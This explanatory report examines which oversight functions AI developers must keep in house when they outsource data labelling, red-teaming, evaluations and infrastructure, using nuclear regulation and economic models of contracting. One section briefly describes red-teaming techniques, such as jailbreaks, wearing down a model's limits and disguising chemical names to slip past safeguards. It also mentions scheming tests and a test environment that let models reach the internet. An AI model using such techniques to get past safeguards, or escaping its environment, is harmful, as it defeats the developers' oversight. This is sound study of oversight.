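# Which AI Oversight Functions a Developer Must Keep in House When It Outsources Work

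## What AI developers buy from contractors and what it takes to supervise them

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains an AI model and answers for its safety. These companies employ large research staffs, but they also pay contractors, which can be outside firms or individuals, for much of the work that goes into a model. Contractors write and grade the examples a model learns from, attack the model to find flaws, build and run tests of what it can do, and house the computers it runs on. Much of this work affects safety. A model trained on wrong grades learns wrong answers, and a badly built test can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

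Operators of nuclear power stations buy engineering and safety analysis in much the same way, and their regulators have had to say how much an operator must still know for itself. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) developed the idea of the "intelligent customer", an organisation that knows enough about the work it buys to order, supervise and judge it. *The “Intelligent Customer”*, by Human Factors 101, extends the idea to every complex or safety-critical organisation. It is an open question whether the idea fits AI developers, and for which parts of their work.

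### Four kinds of outsourced work

Data labelling is human work that produces or judges examples used to train or test a model. For a long time it mostly meant tagging pictures and text, but developers now ask for something closer to professional work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a former freelance journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a project for the data company Mercor. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria an ideal answer has to meet. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Developers pay for such criteria because most professional work, such as financial analysis, has no automatic check comparable to running a piece of code to see if it works.

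Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to figures from The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. bianet's *Humans in the machine* adds Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* adds Turing and Invisible. China has newer suppliers, including UniPat, and Mercor plans to open an Asian office to court Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

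Contractors are also expanding beyond labels. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes data companies that sell whole tasks, the simulated software in which a model attempts them, and "verifiers", which check whether the model has succeeded. A developer that thinks it is buying data may therefore be buying something very similar to a test.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. The developer receives attacks that worked, with enough detail to repeat them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes testers who write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), wear down its limits over a long conversation, or look for cases in which two safety policies conflict. Some attacks require subject knowledge. For example, a chemist can name a compound in a notation that the safeguards may fail to recognise.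 OpenAI recruits outside experts into its own red-teaming network. Specialist security firms also do this work, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which is not a commercial supplier.

A request for expert opinion can look similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biologists who tried their own scenarios on a model that refused nothing, then scored how much it would help a novice. They were judging what the model could do, and there were no safeguards to attack.

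An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The supplier may deliver the tasks, the scoring method, the result, or all of these with a written report. Today's models work through long tasks with tools, so the supplier also has to build an evaluation environment, meaning the machines, network and task materials in which it tests the model. The model runs inside a "harness", the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. These choices affect the result, so a buyer can learn little from a score without knowing the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skill in which increasing the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59 per cent.

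There are few suppliers. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not set), and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology. Irregular tests their hacking skills. OpenAI names Irregular as the partner whose misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet.

Infrastructure means the data centres, chips, networks and storage on which a developer trains, tests and runs its models. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent it out. The developer gets computing capacity for a period, and the cloud company commits to keeping the machines running and keeping intruders out. The developer relies on this service every hour, and its models and data sit on the cloud company's equipment throughout.

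The most obvious reason for developers to use contractors is scale. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimates that about a billion people use AI systems, in tens of languages, and doubts that any internal team has a fluent speaker of each. Developers also need rare skills, but few would keep a virologist busy all year, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that outside experts spare a company from keeping large standing teams for every possible risk. Contractors add staff in the weeks before a release, and rented computers are available sooner than a data centre that the developer would have to build. For red-teaming and evaluation, developers want a second opinion, since people who built a model tend to look for the faults they already expect. Even so, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the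 safety testing stays with the developers' own teams.

### The five customer functions

In its guide for inspectors, ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the regulator defines the intelligent customer by what the organisation is able to do. The definition has five parts, in the order in which a purchase runs:

1. knowing the need: understanding where and when work is needed;
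2. specifying: saying what the contractor has to do;
3. setting standards: understanding and fixing how good the work must be;
4. supervising: overseeing and controlling the work while it goes on;
5. reviewing and accepting: evaluating the finished work and deciding whether to take it.

The capability belongs to the organisation, so different people may hold different parts of it. An engineer may know why the work is needed while a colleague in another department knows how to check it.

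### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to answer health questions better and orders 10,000 expert-graded medical answers from a labelling firm. The model writes the answers, physicians grade them, and the developer trains the next version on the grades. This example is hypothetical, but Hornstein and Weinberg describe startups that contract with medical doctors, among others, to grade what AI models write (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

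Before a developer contacts a supplier, someone on its staff has to know what is wrong with the model's medical answers. The model might have the facts but fail to ask which other drugs a patient takes, or it might give sound advice in English and poor advice in Vietnamese. Grades from physicians may help with both problems. They would help much less if the model's information about drug approvals were two years old, and a search tool might then be the better purchase. The person who decides what to buy must have read many of the model's failures, have enough medical judgement to recognise them, and understand how training on grades changes the model's behaviour.

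An order for "10,000 graded answers" to medical questions leaves much of the work undefined. It could mean one answer to each of 10,000 questions, or five answers to each of 2,000. If one physician spends ten minutes grading each answer, the job takes about 1,700 hours; with three physicians per answer, it takes 5,000. The developer also has to decide which specialties and which countries' guidelines the questions cover, whether they are written as a patient or a doctor would ask them, and whether graders may use an AI model. Graders could mark each answer right or wrong, or score it against a list of thirty criteria, and the two methods produce data for different kinds of training. Whoever writes the specification therefore needs to know how the training team will use the grades, and needs enough medical knowledge to see that a dermatologist shouldn't grade answers about chest pain.

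Setting standards is harder than it looks, because good physicians disagree. A contract might require that two graders agree on 80 per cent of answers. But if the model is right nine times in ten, two graders who read nothing and mark 90 per cent of answers "correct" at random will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

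Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded answers by five AI models to the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1 per cent of answers on average, which gave a kappa of only 0.61. They hardly agreed on how difficult the questions were (0.21 on a related measure). A developer that demanded a kappa of 0.9 would be asking for more consistency than these physicians showed, and the easiest way for a contractor to supply it would be to tell its graders what to put. The person who sets the standard must know how much agreement is realistic for the question the graders face, and must also decide which errors matter most, since passing a dangerous dose is worse than marking down a clumsy sentence.

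Once grading starts, the developer has to supervise people it has probably never met. Katya's managers at Mercor spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. A physician in her position can't tell whether an answer is meant for a worried parent or a hospital doctor unless the instructions make that clear, and any question she has must go through the contractor's managers. Working conditions can also change the product. Victoria, a communications expert, told bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled, and that workers weren't paid for assignments that ran over. In the medical contract, a supervisor needs to know how long careful grading takes so that she can judge what a cut from ten minutes to four would do. She needs to see each grade as it arrives, with a record of who gave it. She also needs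 to notice when graders start to interpret a criterion differently from how the developer meant it, and to have the authority to stop the work.

Acceptance is the customer's formal decision that delivered work meets its specification and may be relied on. To decide, the developer might have its own physicians regrade 300 of the 10,000 answers. They will disagree with some of the grades, and someone must work out why. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers from 11 AI models. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it varied widely depending on which model wrote the answer. The share of cases with low agreement ranged from about 5 per cent for some models to almost 29 per cent for others. A disagreement in the sample may therefore come from a careless grader or from an answer on which competent physicians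 differ, and the reviewer needs enough medical knowledge to tell which.

Developers can also measure the effect of the grades instead of inspecting them. According to 硅星人, developers have begun to train models with and without a batch of bought data to see what it contributes, and to blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. This comparison requires engineers who know training, and it doesn't show whether the advice has become safer or only more agreeable to read.

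The reviewer must also ask what the work is good enough for. A file that works well for training might be poor evidence in a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the file contains no questions about pregnancy, it can't support any claim about advice to pregnant women, even if every grade in it is correct. Human Factors 101 says of safety cases in general that the customer has to know what should be there to see what is missing.

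### Doing the work, supervising it and answering for it

In the example, the physicians do the grading and the developer's staff supervise it, meaning they can examine the work and change how it is done. Being accountable for the work is separate from supervising it. If the finished model generates a response telling a patient to double a dose, the developer must answer for that, even if the labelling firm broke its contract and owes the developer a refund. Similarly, ONR allows nuclear operators to contract out work but not to delegate their overall responsibility for safety. A developer can therefore be accountable for work that nobody on its staff was able to supervise.

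A worker can count as in-house without being on the developer's payroll. ONR uses the term "core safety capability" for the knowledge, experience and staff that an organisation must hold itself to stay in control of safety. It allows this capability to include selected embedded contractors, who are contractors' workers that the customer trains, manages and supervises like its own staff. A contract physician who sits with the developer's training team and takes instructions from its managers could supervise the labelling firm for the developer. The labelling firm's own medical director could not fill this role, because she answers to the firm being supervised.

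### Contractors and independent assessors

A contractor supplies work to the developer under a commercial contract, and the developer decides what to do with it. A hospital group that grades the 10,000 answers is a contractor. An independent assessor is an outside body that judges a developer's safety claims and reports its own conclusions. A medical college would be an assessor if it chose its own way to test the developer's claim that its chatbot gives safe advice, and published what it found.

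In practice the two roles overlap, because much the same organisations do both. The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes for which developers bring in outside testers. "Confirmation" checks whether the developer's own tests were sound. "Robustness" tests the model by methods other than the developer's. "Supplementation" gives the developer expertise or extra staff, which amounts to contracting whatever the supplier is called. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for auditors, who should rigorously check the developer's claims and practices, have deep access to non-public information, and be free from commercial or political influence.

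To tell a contractor from an independent assessor, it is more useful to ask who chooses the question and the method, and whether the outside organisation can publish an unwelcome answer, than to ask whether it is paid. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and no payment depends on the result. It also reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and they need its approval to publish. Some of the contract excerpts it has released call the assessor "Supplier".

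### What a developer might buy, and what it would still need to know

A developer can buy more than the grading. It could pay a consultancy to find out where the model's medical answers fail, a panel of professors to write the criteria, and a rival labelling firm to check the first firm's work. Each purchase hands over at least part of one customer function, but it also creates new contracted work that the developer must specify and accept. The question is therefore which of the five functions a developer can buy for each type of work (labelling, red-teaming, evaluation and infrastructure), and how much it must know to use what it buys. A separate question is which judgements outsiders should make because the developer has an interest in the answer, even if it has all the knowledge it needs.

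Sources disagree on how much knowledge is enough. Human Factors 101 would ask the developer whether it could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and when it last did so. ONR says a customer must understand the limits of an analysis and be able to challenge it, but need not be able to carry it out. Under the stricter Human Factors 101 test, the developer in the example needs physicians who could grade the answers themselves, while under ONR's it needs people who can tell when a physician has graded them badly.

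## Theory: why a buyer needs knowledge of work it does not do

ONR and Human Factors 101 disagree about how much a buyer must know, but both assume it must know something. A developer might reasonably ask why it can't hire good contractors and trust them. Economists have studied this problem for buyers such as patients, car owners, governments and manufacturers. Their models show how a supplier can exploit a buyer who cannot judge the work, and when a buyer can safely do without that knowledge.

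### Goods that the buyer cannot judge after delivery

A shopper can judge clothes, which economists call search goods, by looking at them, and wine, an experience good, by drinking it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, for which repair services are the usual example. The seller of a credence good knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer may never find out whether he got it.

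*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a small model to show how an expert can cheat a customer. The customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major problem, which only an expensive treatment fixes. He doesn't know which. The expert diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment, carries one out and bills him. She can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive treatment for a minor one (overtreatment), or giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one (overcharging).

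The car works afterwards in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. Only undertreatment leaves it broken, so a satisfied customer has learned very little about the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Overtreatment of uninformed patients would produce this difference, but doctors' families may also differ from other patients in their health or their attitude to surgery.

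AI developers buy both experience goods and credence goods, sometimes from the same supplier. Rented computing capacity is mostly an experience good, because the developer notices within minutes when the machines stop. Protection against intruders at the same data centre is a credence good, because a year without a known break-in could mean strong defences, no serious attackers, or an undetected break-in. In safety work, reassuring results are the hardest for a buyer to judge. If a red-teaming report lists forty working attacks, the developer can repeat them, but a report with none could come from a robust model or from weak testers. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability also looks much the same whether or not the testers worked hard.

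The customer in this model doesn't always need technical knowledge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that fraud disappears, at no cost, under three conditions. All customers must have the same chance of a major problem and value a repair equally. Each customer must be committed to being treated by the expert who makes the diagnosis. The market must also have either "liability", meaning that an expert cannot get away with undertreatment, or "verifiability", meaning that the customer can observe and prove which treatment he received.

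When customers can verify which repair they received, the right prices can keep a garage from recommending the wrong one. Suppose an oil change costs the garage $50 and a new engine costs it $2,000. If the garage charges $150 and $2,100, it earns $100 either way and has no reason to mislead the customer. If it charges $2,500 for the engine, it earns $400 more by recommending a new engine. Customers can work this out from the prices, so garages attract them by charging the same margin on every job.

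This works only if customers know the garage's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Their analysis also leaves out differences in experts' ability and any diagnostic effort that the customer can't see. Hidden effort is a large part of the problem in outsourced AI work, because a grade that took a physician four minutes looks the same as one that took her ten. Liability is also hard to establish. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice a year after training, the developer may not be able to trace the fault to a particular batch of grades.

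Verifiability is easier to arrange. Car owners ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot, and a developer can ask an evaluation firm for the full record of every test run. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but the owner must be able to assess the damage to tell whether it needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself might have no credence-goods problem.

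### Paying for what the buyer can measure

A developer could try to solve the problem with a bonus for good results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this can make the work worse. In their model a worker divides her effort among several tasks, written as t. The employer can't see effort directly. It sees signals x, such as a count of finished items, and pays a wage

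w = αx + β

where β is a fixed sum and α is the set of rates paid on the signals. The worker chooses the efforts that give her the most pay after subtracting the personal cost of her effort, C(t).

Suppose a physician grading for a labelling firm can spend attention on finishing more grades or on thinking harder about each one, and finds an extra minute of either equally taxing. She will divide her time between the two only if an extra minute of each earns her the same amount. If the firm pays per grade and can't measure care, she earns money only for speed, and a higher rate per grade gives her more reason to rush. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the output well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding the tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. A fixed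 wage still depends on the worker taking some care without being rewarded for it.

They point to the electronics industry, where firms tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some aspects of sales performance are hard to measure. They also note that a publication may pay freelance writers by the word but give staff reporters a salary. These patterns fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

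An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and pay only the first person by results. A developer could pay one group of physicians per grade for routine questions and another by the hour for questions on which physicians disagree. Someone with medical knowledge has to sort the questions first.

### Quality that the contract leaves out

Contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee everything that might affect quality. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a company to do so. The manager of the prison can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society (B) and the cost of running the prison (C) are then

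B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money the cost cut saves, b(e) is the damage it does to quality, and β(i) is the value of the improvement minus its running costs. Both kinds of change are possible without breaking the contract.

A contractor keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so it looks for cuts until the last unit of effort saves one unit of cost (c′(e) = 1). The two parties together would do best if it stopped earlier, when the last unit of effort saves one unit of cost net of damage (c′(e) − b′(e) = 1). Suppose a contractor spends $5,000 of effort finding a cut that saves $10,000 and does $8,000 of damage. The contractor gains $5,000, but the two parties together lose $3,000. A government employee would need permission for the cut and would bargain for a share of the net $2,000, and even half of that would not cover the $5,000 of effort.

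An employee gains less than a contractor from making improvements. Suppose an idea is worth $10,000 and takes $4,000 of effort. A contractor has to negotiate with the government to be paid for it, gets half the value, and gains $1,000 after effort. If the government could use half the value of an employee's idea without the employee, the employee can bargain only over the other half. The employee would get $2,500, which is less than the effort is worth, and so doesn't pursue the idea. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors always have lower costs, while quality may be higher or lower. The case for in-house work is strongest when cost cuts do serious damage and improvements matter little, or when employees also have good reasons to make improvements.

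Their model assumes that the savings from a cost cut always exceed the damage it does. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases such as a contractor that fails to train prison guards. Safety work may often be such a case, because the harm from a model escaping its evaluation environment would far outweigh a few days saved on setting that environment up.

The buyer in this model sees quality fall but cannot prove it to a court, so knowledge alone doesn't solve the problem. A developer with expert staff but a vague contract may see the work get worse and have no remedy except to switch suppliers. It would do better to keep what Hart and colleagues call residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract doesn't mention. For example, it could require its approval before a labelling firm changes who does the grading, or before an evaluation firm changes the network around a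 model. These rights are useful only if someone at the developer can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one.

### An inspection model

A simple calculation shows how much a reviewer's knowledge is worth. A contractor saves s on each item by cutting corners. The developer audits a share a of the items, chosen at random, and its reviewers recognise a bad item with probability q. If they catch one, the contractor loses F. The expected loss from cutting corners on an item is a × q × F, so honesty pays when

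a × q × F ≥ s

Suppose on the order for 10,000 graded medical answers, the labelling firm saves $20 on each answer by hurrying its physicians and loses $200 for each bad grade the developer catches. A regrade takes ten minutes.

| Chance that a reviewer recognises a bad grade (q) | Share to audit (a) | Answers to regrade | Hours of regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | about 1,110 | 185 |
| 0.3 | 33% | about 3,330 | 555 |
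| 0.1 | 100% | 10,000 | 1,670 |
| 0.05 | no share is enough | – | – |

A developer with weak reviewers can compensate by auditing more, unless q is below s/F, here 0.1. Below that threshold, the contractor profits from cutting corners even if the developer audits every answer. A bigger penalty would also help. If the developer regrades only 300 of the 10,000 answers, it needs a penalty of about $740 per bad grade if q is 0.9, and about $2,220 if q is 0.3.

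This assumes that reviewers never reject good work. If they wrongly reject a good grade with probability f, an honest contractor also pays penalties, and the condition becomes

a × (q − f) × F ≥ s

False rejections barely raise the audit share when reviewers are good, from 11 to 12 per cent with q = 0.9 and f = 0.05. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.2, they raise it from 33 to 100 per cent. If reviewers reject good and bad work equally often, the contractor has no reason to be careful, however many answers they check. False rejections are a real danger in medical grading because competent physicians often disagree.

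The penalty may also be smaller than it looks. If the contract only entitles the developer to a refund of $40 an answer, F is $40. Good reviewers would then have to audit 56 per cent of the answers, and reviewers at 0.3 could not deter the contractor at any audit rate. Even a large penalty in the contract does little to deter the contractor if it can't pay or the developer can't prove its case.

Audits sized for deterrence don't find many mistakes. In the first three rows of the table, a × q is 0.1, so a bad grade has a one in ten chance of being found. This is enough to deter a contractor that calculates its profits. But deterrence doesn't work on a contractor that doesn't know its physicians are misreading the instructions, and the audits miss nine in ten of those errors. To find honest mistakes, the developer needs a higher a × q than deterrence requires, and once it audits everything,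 only better reviewers can raise it. The number of labels to sample when estimating an error rate is a separate statistical question.

The contractor must also believe that the audits will continue. If the audits work, reviewers find few bad grades, and a manager looking for savings may decide that the audits are unnecessary. Cutting corners would then become profitable again.

The model fits labelling best, because labels come in thousands of similar items that a developer can sample. An evaluation might arrive as one environment and one report. The developer can examine all of it, so a = 1, and the result then depends on whether its reviewers would recognise a bad test and whether the firm would lose enough if they did. The model also does not cover whether the developer ordered the right work. For example, reviewers can confirm that all 10,000 grades are correct when the chatbot needed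 a search tool instead.

### How an organisation keeps the ability to judge

The model treats q as a fixed number, but a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and apply it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the underlying concepts.

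Firms often get this capacity as a by-product of other work. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that firms that do their own research and development make better use of outside findings, and report that manufacturing experience helps a firm recognise better production methods. A firm that outsources all of its research or production therefore also loses the practice that kept its staff able to judge that work.

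Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can do little to regain this capacity by hiring experts or consultants when the knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other activities. New technical staff take considerable time to become useful because they have to learn the firm's routines, needs and contacts, much of which nobody has written down. A newly hired physician can recognise bad medical advice on her first day, but she would need longer to learn which errors in the grades will change the next model's behaviour. A firm also can't rely on one gifted "gatekeeper" to follow outside developments, because the colleagues who receive the information need enough background to understand it.

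When a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never catch up. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and give two causes. A firm that has stopped learning doesn't recognise the developments that should change its mind about the field. And each year without investment makes it more expensive to start again, because new knowledge builds on old. A firm also needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of having it, so a developer that has lost its evaluation experts may not realise that the loss is a problem.

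Cohen and Levinthal derive lockout from the way learning accumulates. They write about innovation, not the supervision of contractors, and they don't measure how quickly a supervisor forgets. But if their account holds for reviewers, the tests of ONR and Human Factors 101 are more alike than they look. A reviewer may not need to be able to do the whole job, as ONR says, but she probably won't keep recognising bad work unless she does some of it herself. Cohen and Levinthal also describe knowledge that outsiders can absorb without special training, and a firm gains nothing by doing its own research to understand such knowledge.

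*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) uses a study of aircraft engine control systems to explain why firms know more than they make. The companies studied bought equipment, components and specialised knowledge from networks of suppliers. They still needed to know more than their own production required, because the technologies in an engine improve at different speeds, so one part can lag behind or outpace the rest, and because parts affect one another in ways that nobody can predict from the parts alone. The extra knowledge let a company coordinate its suppliers and combine their work, which the researchers call systems integration.

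*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) uses the example of Fujitsu, a maker of hard disk drives. When drives consisted of standard parts, Fujitsu and its competitors relied heavily on outside suppliers, but Fujitsu, unlike the others, kept researching the parts it bought and how they worked together. When a new kind of read head, the magneto-resistive head, required manufacturers to redesign the parts together, Fujitsu coped best. One success can't show how often such research helps, and some firms may have kept paying for knowledge they never used.

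Other economists think that firms can buy knowledge in modules, as they buy parts. If everyone agrees exactly how the parts connect, a firm can choose and combine them without knowing what is inside. This seems reasonable for some of what developers buy. A developer doesn't need to understand a data centre's cooling system if the contract states how much computing power it gets and it can check the amount with meters. The approach suits evaluations less well, because their results depend on the combination of model, tools and test conditions. A developer that bought an evaluation designed for last year's models would need someone who could tell that it now let the model process too little text.

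### Whether the market can supply the missing knowledge

Contractors often know more than the developer's own staff could. An evaluation firm that tests models for five developers sees failures that none of the five would see alone, and a virologist practises her subject every day. In the prison model, contractors also have better reasons to look for improvements than employees who are easy to replace. These are good reasons to let specialists do the work. Specialists can also write much of the specification when a developer needs the same thing as their other clients, such as a standard test for a well-known attack. Their experience helps less with questions about one model's peculiar faults or what the developer plans to do with the result, since the developer's staff know more about both.

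Reputation could protect a developer that knows little, because a contractor with many clients has a lot to lose. Suppose ten developers buy the same evaluation, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they examine it separately and share their findings, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With the earlier figures, that would be more than enough to keep the contractor honest. But the calculation holds only if they miss flaws for different reasons. If they all lack the same knowledge, ten are no more likely to notice the flaw than one. They also have to share their findings, which competitors under confidentiality agreements may not do.

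Reputation disciplines suppliers best when failures become visible soon after the purchase. A bad data supplier can lose its reputation quickly, because developers can measure what its data adds to a model. Hart and colleagues find that competition gives private suppliers exactly the right incentives if customers buy directly and can assess quality. They consider this plausible for education but probably wrong for health care. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are closer to health care, because a developer may not find out that an evaluation missed a capability until someone uses it. The developer's threat to switch suppliers is also weak if only two or three firms can do the work.

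The remaining option is to pay a second contractor to check the first, as patients do when they ask for a second opinion. In the model of Dulleck and Kerschbamer, each extra diagnosis costs the customer the same as the first, so second opinions make sense when diagnosis is cheap compared with treatment. Checking an evaluation is good value when an expert can read its records in much less time than it took to build and run. Regrading a medical answer takes about as long as grading it, so the developer would have to check only a sample. The checker should also have nothing to gain from what it finds. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that those who prescribe drugs don't profit from selling them. Similarly, a developer can refuse to buy extra testing from the firm that recommended it.

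If a developer's own staff could recognise only one bad grade in twenty, hiring a checker with q = 0.9 would bring the audit share back to 11 per cent. But the check is a credence good too, because a report that approves 1,110 grades looks the same whether or not the checker read them. If the developer hires another firm to check the checker, it has the same problem with that firm. At each stage, the developer has to choose the firm, specify what to check, and understand the report.

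Two contractors will also disagree, even if both are honest. If each graded all 10,000 answers and they agreed as often as the physicians in the German clinical study, they would differ on about 1,600. A third contractor could settle these by majority vote, but the majority might share a mistake, such as relying on the same outdated guideline. Someone who understands the medical question has to decide which disagreements matter.

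The developer can avoid an endless chain of checkers by testing one against answers it already knows. Suppose the checker saves $10 an item by approving grades without reading them and loses $200 for each planted bad grade it approves. If it can't tell which grades are planted, skipping the reading is no longer profitable once 5 per cent of them are (0.05 × $200 = $10), or about 56 in a batch of 1,110. A developer could also test a firm that reviews evaluations by hiding a flaw in an environment and seeing whether the firm finds it. This takes far less labour than repeating the check, but the developer needs someone who can make the errors convincing and be sure that they are errors. If it buys the planted errors too, it still has to be able to judge their quality.

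## Regulation: what nuclear operators, banks and drug sponsors must keep in house

The economic models explain why a buyer needs to understand the work it buys, but not how many people must understand it or whether they must be employees. Regulators of nuclear power stations, banks and drug trials have written rules on both points. The British nuclear rules are the most detailed. They date from a period when operators cut their own staff and hired contractors to replace them.

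### How British nuclear regulators developed the idea

For decades, most of Britain's nuclear operators were government-owned and had large technical staffs. In 1996 the newer power stations passed to a private company, British Energy, whose two subsidiaries held the operating licences. Both subsidiaries had cut staff before the sale and soon began to cut more.

The *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), by the Health and Safety Executive, then the nuclear regulator, said that nuclear power companies commonly used contractors and that this had not so far caused major difficulties. But because outsourcing moves knowledge and experience to a third party, the report said, an operator had to be able to use a contractor's work "intelligently". It had to judge the consequences of departing from the contractor's recommendations, or of work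 that was badly conceived or badly done.

Inspectors audited Dounreay, a nuclear reprocessing site in Scotland, to examine the effects of "contractorisation", the industry's word for handing work to contractors (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1998). Their report of September 1998 made 143 recommendations. Two years later, the operator had fully closed nine of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Independent reported that Dounreay's managers reversed the privatisation of staff jobs after a series of dangerous incidents, in a reorganisation of more than 60 posts that oversaw safety.

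The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, audited British Energy in 1999 and interviewed more than 250 people at its two subsidiaries and their main contractors. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, filed the audit report with the US nuclear regulator when a company half owned by British Energy sought the licence for an American plant.

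British Energy's managers had planned the job cuts assuming that there would be less work. The work did not shrink in the English subsidiary, so the company hired contractors, including some employees it had just let go. The remaining staff then had to supervise the contractors on top of their own jobs. Nobody had worked out the minimum set of skills the company needed, and in several specialised subjects it had only one expert left. Managers were supposed to meet certain conditions before they released anyone, but they had weakened some of these, for example by changing "provide a trained replacement" to "provide training".

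The Scottish subsidiary kept a register of qualified people for each safety role. The register listed only contractors in some subjects and nobody in at least one. The inspectors concluded that the company could not rely on its own staff's expertise for every safety decision. They had also expected an entry to lapse when a person stopped practising the skill, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of how firms lose knowledge. No part of the company had all the criteria the inspectors were looking for.

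Neither subsidiary had a policy on using contractors. The inspectorate saw no immediate danger at the stations, but it told both subsidiaries to stop cutting staff until they could predict their workload reliably and show that the cuts would not affect safety. It also questioned a plan for them to share one technical team, because employees of one licensed company would be advising the other's power stations. Each licence holder had to be an intelligent customer, even when dealing with a sister company.

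The audit report bases this duty on liability. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a licence holder must pay for injury or damage from a nuclear accident at its site, up to a set limit, whether or not it was at fault. It cannot pass this liability on. The inspectors reasoned that the licence holder must therefore control the site through its own staff. Besides negotiating and managing contracts, those staff had to understand the plant's safety features and make sure that work met safety standards.

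### The seven principles

ONR, which later took over the inspectorate's work, sets out its present expectations in NS-TAST-GD-049, the guide from which the five customer functions come. Issue 7.2, published in July 2024, contains seven principles. The operator should:

1. keep a core safety capability, so that it can control and oversee nuclear safety at all times;
2. stay accountable for the safety of its whole business, including contractors' work;
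3. have a company policy on what to do in house and what to buy, which takes account of safety;
4. keep an intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that could affect nuclear safety;
5. give such work only to competent contractors with enough resources and a sound management system;
6. make sure that contractors' staff understand why their work matters to safety, and coordinate with them;
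7. check that the work reaches the required level of safety and quality in practice.

ONR's *Supply chain management arrangements for the procurement of nuclear safety related items* (2024) explains that the regulator writes these guides for its inspectors and that they are not legal requirements. Their force comes from the conditions attached to every site licence, and breaking one is a crime. Condition 36 dates from the months between the British Energy audit and the release of its findings. It now requires an operator to keep adequate staff and money, and to control any change to its organisation that may affect safety.

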